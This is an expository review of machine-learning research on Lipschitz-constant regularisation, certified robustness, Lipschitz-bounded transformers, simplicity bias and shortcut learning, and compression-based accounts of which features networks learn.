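In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) added a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant times half the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. They estimated each norm by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector v by the weight matrix W, then by its transpose, and repeats. If W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, each round multiplies v's component in the first direction by 9 and leaves the other unchanged, so v soon points in the direction W stretches most. One round per training step was enough because weights change little between steps. The penalty shrinks only the largest stretching factor of each matrix, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them in proportion.

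In eight comparisons on small photographs, the penalty always gave higher test accuracy than no regularisation, and it beat weight decay in six. The gains were larger with large batches. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 with batches of 4,096, test accuracy was 63.9% without regularisation, 67.1% with weight decay and 69.7% with the penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty.

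Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, replace the penalty with a cap on each layer's norm. After every training step, they rescale any layer that exceeds the cap. With a cap of 4, for example, they multiply the weights of a layer with norm 6 by 2/3. They also point out that, for convolutional layers, Yoshida and Miyato compute the norm of a rearranged table of weights, and that this norm can differ greatly from the layer's true spectral norm.

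These are their test accuracies for VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 88.4% | 56.1% |
| Spectral-norm cap | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Batch normalisation | 90.5% | 64.2% |
| Batch normalisation and cap | 93.3% | 70.2% |

Capping the Lipschitz constant improved accuracy only a little by itself, but adding the cap to batch normalisation raised accuracy by three to six points over batch normalisation alone. The gain was less than one point in residual networks that already used batch normalisation. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty lowered the accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 to 87.3%, although they had reported a small gain for a similar network.

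Gouk and colleagues tested the cap on ten tabular datasets, using a version that measures a change in the input by the largest change in any single coordinate. Without other regularisation, this version significantly raised accuracy on two datasets and significantly lowered it on two others, in one case from 82.3% to 76.4%.

These caps still allow the whole network to have a very large Lipschitz constant. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the researchers capped each layer's constant at 4, which guarantees only that the constant of a 19-layer network is below 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion.

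Penalising the input Jacobian at the training points acts on the function more directly. The usual penalty is the network's geometric complexity. Yoshida and Miyato considered this approach impractical because each training step needs the derivative of the Jacobian with respect to every weight. It has since become feasible for small networks, but when Zhang, Li and colleagues tried such a penalty on a small vision transformer, it did not improve test accuracy.

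### Orthogonal layers

A stricter method makes every weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the whole network's constant is at most 1.

ReLU works badly in networks that limit each layer's spectral norm, because it discards part of its input. Suppose such a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and must compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If both layers have a spectral norm of 1, the hidden neurons can receive x/√2 and −x/√2. ReLU keeps the positive value and replaces the other with zero, so the output layer can produce at most |x|/2.

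GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, solves this problem. It turns the same two values into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. Sorting only rearranges the entries of a vector, so it also preserves the vector's length.

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the matrix by a small rotation at each step. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This takes little enough computation to train image classifiers with one to two billion weights.

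### A constant of 1 allows any decision boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a small constant does not restrict what a classifier can do. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. More generally, the distance to a decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz however intricate the boundary is. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit 99.96% of random labels on CIFAR-100. A constant of 1 therefore does not prevent memorisation, and cannot by itself explain generalisation.

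They attribute the poor accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. For a label y of +1 or −1, the two-class cross-entropy is

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x)))

where τ is the temperature, usually 1. (Here the temperature multiplies the score; in temperature scaling it divides it.) Unlike an unconstrained network, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep reducing this loss by scaling up its scores, so it may sacrifice some examples to gain confidence on others.

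Suppose 90 training examples have the input 0 and the label +1, and ten have the input 0.2 and the label −1. The function 0.1 − x has a constant of 1 and classifies all of them correctly, but training may prefer another function. A 1-Lipschitz function can differ by at most 0.2 between the two inputs, and the lowest loss uses all of that difference. What remains is to choose the value at 0, which depends on the temperature:

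| Temperature τ | f(0) | f(0.2) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.02 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.257 | 0.057 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.164 | −0.036 | 100% |

Below a temperature τ of about 14, the best function under this loss assigns every example to the majority class. At τ = 1, the 90 majority examples are very robust, since no change smaller than 2.22 can flip their predicted label. At τ = 20, every prediction is correct, but a change of 0.164 can flip the majority examples and a change of 0.036 can flip the minority examples. These distances add up to 0.2, the gap between the classes, so making one class more robust makes the other less robust.

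Training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 20 is equivalent to training a 20-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss. The temperature and the Lipschitz constant therefore act as a single setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. After tuning the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 1-Lipschitz network of only 0.4 million weights.

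Temperature also affected the generalisation gap as the amount of training data varied. At low temperatures, the gap was small but accuracy stopped improving early. At high temperatures, the networks needed more data to close the gap. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses temperature in the same way for networks that label every pixel of an image.

### Accuracy and robustness at fixed constants

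Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same loss but different upper limits on the Lipschitz constant. They measured robustness in two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a suite of attacks searches for harmful changes of length up to 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network is provably correct under every change of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

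| Limit on the constant | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| None | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |

Tightening the limit from 128 to 4 lowered accuracy by ten points but raised accuracy under attack by 19 points. Tightening it further to 1 reduced both, because a network cannot be robustly correct about images that it misclassifies even without an attack. The unconstrained network in the last row also had a different architecture, so the limit may not account for all of the difference in its results.

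Certified accuracy falls faster than accuracy under attack because the proof assumes that scores change as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows. With a constant of L, the difference between two class scores can change by up to √2·L per unit of input change. Certifying a prediction against input changes of size up to 0.14 therefore requires the top score to lead by 0.2 when L = 1, but by about 26 when L = 128.

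Chiron and colleagues also developed a way to choose the limit automatically. After each pass through the data, they check on held-out images whether the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, then lower the limit if the network is overconfident and raise it if it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled near 35, almost regardless of where it started. With only 1,000 training images it settled at 5.2.

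Larger models can recover some of the lost accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made their 1-Lipschitz network four times wider, which raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy for changes up to length 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which fitting noisy data smoothly requires many parameters. On all of ImageNet, their model with two billion weights reached 57.0% accuracy, still far below ordinary classifiers, and 41.2% certified accuracy for changes up to length 36/255.

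On CIFAR-10, a 1-Lipschitz network with 512 million weights reached 92.7% accuracy, about the same as the unconstrained network in the table, but its training data also included synthetic images. Without the synthetic images, making the networks larger eventually lowered certified accuracy even as ordinary accuracy rose. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which a Lipschitz constant of 1 apparently did not prevent.

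### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers need changes to their architecture before their Lipschitz constant can be bounded. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation and scaled down the products inside attention. They also replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. If each block is 1-Lipschitz, the average keeps the constant at 1, whereas the sum can double it at every block, and twelve blocks could raise it to 4,096. After every training step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix.

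In 2,400 training runs with small image classifiers and transformers, the optimiser Muon gave both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. A likely reason is that each Muon update has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η, whereas AdamW's updates have no such limit. With Muon and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight matrix with spectral norm w shrinks by 0.1ηw per step and grows by at most η, so its norm cannot rise above 10.

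A transformer with two million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, while the unconstrained baseline reached 39.4%. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limits on the weights until the bound was 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

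The true constant of that last model is probably far smaller than the bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee about sensitivity. The calculation assumes the worst case in every layer, but the largest observed internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The limits on the weights did keep training stable without layer normalisation, whereas the same architecture diverged without those limits.

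### How far enforcement establishes a cause

Jiang and colleagues considered testing complexity measures by adding them to the training loss, but chose to study correlations because a failed test would be hard to interpret. The extra term may make the loss harder to minimise, so training may never reach the fit that the test requires. Gradient training may also favour low values of the measure without the penalty. Researchers cannot switch that preference off, so adding the penalty could change little even if the measure matters.

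Gouk and colleagues' experiment on the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5 shows how enforcement can interfere with training. With moderate caps, small ReLU networks fitted the slow wave but not the fast one. With a cap of 1 per layer, they failed to fit even the slow wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Gouk and colleagues suspect poor optimisation. Another possible reason, suggested by the example of |x|, is that capped ReLU layers cannot use the full slope the cap allows. In either case, the failure does not show that smooth functions generalise badly. The vision transformer result, in which a Jacobian penalty left accuracy unchanged, is equally ambiguous, since ordinary training may already have made that network smooth enough.

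Successful tests can also mislead, because the improvement may not come from the smaller Lipschitz constant. The largest gains in Gouk and colleagues' experiments came from combining the cap with batch normalisation. Shrinking the weights in front of a normalisation layer also increases the effective learning rate, which could explain part of the improvement. Yoshida and Miyato's results rule out one alternative explanation, that their penalty worked by finding flatter minima, because the networks trained with it on CIFAR-100 had the sharpest minima of all those compared. This is probably because a change of a given size is proportionally larger for small weights.

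The causal evidence is strongest for robustness, where a theorem guarantees the effect for a given margin. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. Networks can also become robust without an enforced constant. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, an unconstrained network trained on attacked images reached 87.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.9% under attack. This made it more robust than any network in the table, though without a certificate.

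Test accuracy improved mostly under loose limits that still allowed an enormous constant, while tight limits usually made networks underfit. The Shakespeare transformer may be an exception, because it had a bound below 2 and a lower loss than its baseline. But the baseline was a larger model trained for longer with AdamW, and Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been well tuned.

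## Tasks on which the preference for simple functions does harm

Tight limits on the Lipschitz constant made networks underfit by ruling out functions that the task required. Ordinary training can cause similar harm without any such limit. If a simple feature of the input predicts the training labels, a network may rely on it and ignore features that would work better on new data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears by colour, which fails for polar bears. Earlier studies had found that networks often rely on superficial patterns. Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could control how simple each feature was and how well it predicted the label.

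### One threshold or four

Each example in Shah and colleagues' main dataset consists of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Any one of these numbers is enough to identify the class. The first lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds. They call a feature simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces.

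To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled features by replacing their values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This measure fell to about 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled all 49 others. Scrambling the 49 also barely changed the raw scores, so the network stayed just as confident when almost all the evidence had become random. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a wide network given 249 banded features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy.

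Image classifiers had the same weakness. Shah and colleagues stacked MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs, so that a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Scrambling the photographs did not affect the accuracy of four standard classifiers, but scrambling the digits reduced it to roughly chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the simple feature equals the label, +1 or −1, while the second feature is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. Early in training, the positive examples push a weight on the second feature up about as often as down, so their effects nearly cancel, while every example pushes the weight on the simple feature in the same direction. By the time the simple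 feature fits the labels, its weight is roughly √d times the weight on the second feature, where d is the number of inputs.

In the 50-number dataset, the simple feature does not give the lowest Lipschitz constant. Suppose the output must be at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. A function of the simple feature alone has to rise by 2 across a gap of 0.2, so its constant is at least 10. But examples from different classes differ by at least 0.2 in each of the 50 features, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A function that uses every feature can therefore separate them with a constant of 2/1.41, or about 1.4. Training produced the boundary with the fewest pieces, but the resulting function is about seven times as steep as necessary for the same margin.

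This also makes the network easier to attack. Changing the simple feature by slightly more than 0.1 can flip the prediction, whereas flipping a majority vote of all 50 features would take a change about five times as large in Euclidean norm.

### When the simple feature predicts less well

In another dataset, the simple feature carried no information about the class for 10% of examples, so a network using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features, now with seven bands each, still identified the class perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected architectures and chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. All six reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.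 Deleting the simple feature raised test accuracy to about 100%.

Averaging the predictions of several networks did not help. In a version where the simple feature was right 75% of the time, ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy because all the networks made the same mistakes. Ensembles improved accuracy when all features were equally simple, because different networks then learned different features.

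Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, made networks more robust without making them use complex features. One dataset had ten simple features, each with five bands separated by small gaps, and ten complex features, each with seven bands separated by larger gaps. A classifier using only the simple features can withstand changes of length up to 0.30, while one using all twenty can withstand 0.62. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.25 became fully robust but relied only on the simple features. Training against changes larger than 0.30 failed, with accuracy at 50%.

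Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the size of the initial weights also made no difference. Starting from a network that had already learned the bands helped somewhat, but further training still made it rely partly on the simple feature. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, had more success with the stacked images by using a constrained form of gradient descent over several rounds. Networks from later rounds contained much more information about the photographs. However, related methods for making ensemble members differ did not beat ordinary ensembles in language modelling.

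The digit predicts the label in every stacked training image, so a network that has learned the digits has almost no remaining error from which to learn the photographs. Real datasets usually contain exceptions to a shortcut, and *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that these can eventually overcome it. Suppose 99 of 100 examples follow the shortcut and the network is 99.9% confident in it. Under cross-entropy, each of the 99 then has an error of 0.001, while the exception has an error of 0.999, about ten times the total for the other 99.

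A network can also fit the exceptions without learning anything that generalises, as in the 95% experiment. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) proposes this explanation for poor results on infrared scientific images, where simple spectral cues fit most of the training labels. The network then fits the remaining labels with small variations on those cues, and test accuracy levels off while training accuracy keeps rising.

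### Activation functions learned for each task

The choice of activation function strongly affects the complexity of untrained networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues used this to look for the best bias for each task. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. They trained a network with the curve fixed, then adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out data, and repeated the process. Each round started from new random weights so that the curve would not suit only one network.

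For image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a curve very similar to the widely used GELU. The usual bias toward simple functions therefore seems close to ideal for this task.

The results were different when the networks had to output the class number as a single value. This target is less smooth, because a 1 and a 7 look alike but are six apart, and the numbering of clothes or animals is arbitrary. The table gives accuracy after rounding to the nearest class number:

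| Dataset | ReLU | Learned activation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

Complexity here is the sum of the rises and falls in a network's output between two training examples, after subtracting the straight line between the endpoints. On these regression tasks, more complex networks were more accurate, but classification showed no such relation. Complexity does not explain the whole gain, because on SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy even at the same complexity. An activation function learned on one dataset could also do harm on another, as when the one from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST to 57.6%.

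Learned activation functions helped most on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number. Average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU, 54.0% with an activation function learned separately for each task, and 61.5% with one learned on all the tasks together. On 16 tabular datasets, where a change from Friday to Saturday can alter the answer abruptly, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low.

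Learned activations also weakened the shortcut in a ten-class version of the stacked images. A ReLU network performed at chance when only the photographs were informative, and replacing ReLU with a suitable learned activation raised accuracy. To find that activation, the researchers needed held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which feature was the shortcut. After enough further training, the networks again relied mainly on the digits.

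### Mixed effects in CLIP

Those experiments used small, fully connected networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tested the much larger CLIP models, using smoother activations to make them relatively less sensitive to fine detail. These are the accuracies of the ResNet-50 version after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where β = 1 is ordinary ReLU and lower values are smoother:

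| Test images | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected) | 90.2% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected) | 86.0% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Nine kinds of corruption | 79.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD attack | 41.2% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| MI-FGSM attack | 27.5% | 20.9% | 17.7% |

A stronger bias helped on the newly collected images, and a moderate increase helped on corrupted ones, but both attacks became more successful. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, β = 0.9 gave the best average score for both ResNets. But ResNet-50 improved only on images like those in training, and its score on shifted images fell slightly.

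The paper suggests that classifying attacked images correctly requires a more complex decision boundary. Part of the effect may instead arise because PGD and MI-FGSM rely on the network's gradients and fail when these are uninformative. In a vision transformer, weakening the simplicity bias raised accuracy from 21.7% to 32.5% under PGD but lowered it from 92.6% to 90.6% under Pixle, which rearranges pixels without using gradients. That explanation does not account for ResNet-50, whose accuracy under Pixle also fell, from 15.6% to 3.6% at β = 0.7.

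The smoother activations barely changed the models' overall sensitivity, so none of this contradicts the theorem that, for a given margin, a low Lipschitz constant protects against attacks.

### Paying for a complex feature in bits

How much data does a network need before it gives up a shortcut? Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. Someone who already has the inputs could receive the labels in two parts, a description of a prediction rule p and then whatever the rule gets wrong or leaves uncertain. The total length is

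L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability it gives to the correct label of example i. A label that the rule considers 50% likely costs one bit, and one it considers 99% likely costs about 0.014 bits. The best rule is the one with the shortest total. L(p) is a one-off cost, whereas the cost of the labels grows with the number of examples.

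The following bit costs are invented. Suppose an image's background predicts the label with 89% accuracy, takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label. The animal's shape is 98.7% accurate, takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per label. A third rule also recognises the individual cameras that took the pictures, which takes 12,100 bits and leaves 0.05 bits per label. The total costs in bits are then:

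| Training examples | Background | Shape | Shape and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 2,200 | 12,150 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **3,100** | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 102,100 | **62,100** |

Above 5,000 examples, the shape rule gives the shortest total description, because the 0.4 bits it saves on each label add up to more than the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe it. At 200,000 examples, recognising the cameras also starts to shorten the total, and the rule may then fail on pictures from a new camera. More data therefore first improves and then worsens performance in new conditions. If two features predict the labels equally well, the simpler one gives the shorter description however much data there is, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' main result.

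Marty and colleagues tested the theory with small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time and its shape always matched. In the other, shape matched the label 85% of the time, and colour was useful only in combination with a watermark, a pattern of pixels along the edge of the image. Using the watermark meant memorising 100 patterns. As the training set grew, networks shifted from using colour to using shape in the first version, and from shape to the watermark in the second. When the researchers varied the noise and the number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The shift was gradual, though the theory predicts a sudden one.

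The agreement is less surprising than the correlation suggests, because of how the researchers estimated L(p). They trained the same kind of network on one feature at a time and added up its extra loss before it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature here is one that this kind of network learns from few examples, so the network would naturally prefer it. Still, the theory predicted how much data a switch would take, which a general preference for easy features would not predict.

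It also gives a way to check the experiment in which networks stopped at 95% accuracy. A tenth of the 40,000 examples cannot be predicted from the simple feature, so relying on that feature takes about 4,000 extra bits. Ignoring the bands uses fewer bits overall only if learning them takes at least 4,000 more bits than learning the threshold. This is plausible, since a network that guessed on its first 4,000 examples would already have used 4,000 bits, but Shah and colleagues did not measure it.

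### Simple in which sense, and for which task

A classifier trained on the stacked images is almost perfectly accurate when the digits match the labels, but performs at chance when only the photographs do. Its Lipschitz constant, description length and training data are the same in both cases, so no measure computed from these alone can predict both results.

A preference for simple functions can do harm even when the kind of data stays the same. Suppose a network's function is correct on 64 of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. The true function might match it on all of the other 64 strings or on none of them, so the error there could be 0% or 100%, however simple or complex the network's function is. Choosing a simple function helps only if the true functions also tend to be simple in the same sense. Transformers trained on noisy bits failed for this reason when they settled on a less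 sensitive function than the true one.

It matters which kind of simplicity is meant, because different kinds can favour different functions. In the 50-number dataset, a preference for fewer linear pieces and a preference for a lower Lipschitz constant favoured different functions. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, distinguishes a preference for low frequencies from a preference for simple statistics, such as the average image of each class. It adds that both might result from a preference for patterns that are common in the training data, if common patterns in nature are simple in these ways.

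The same difficulty limits what theorems can guarantee. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) argues that a bound on test error that assumes nothing about the data distribution cannot be tight for every distribution, even if it depends on the training algorithm. Some bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the data are tight. But according to the paper, they do not show which properties of the algorithm and data made learning succeed, so they are about as useful as measuring the error on held-out examples.
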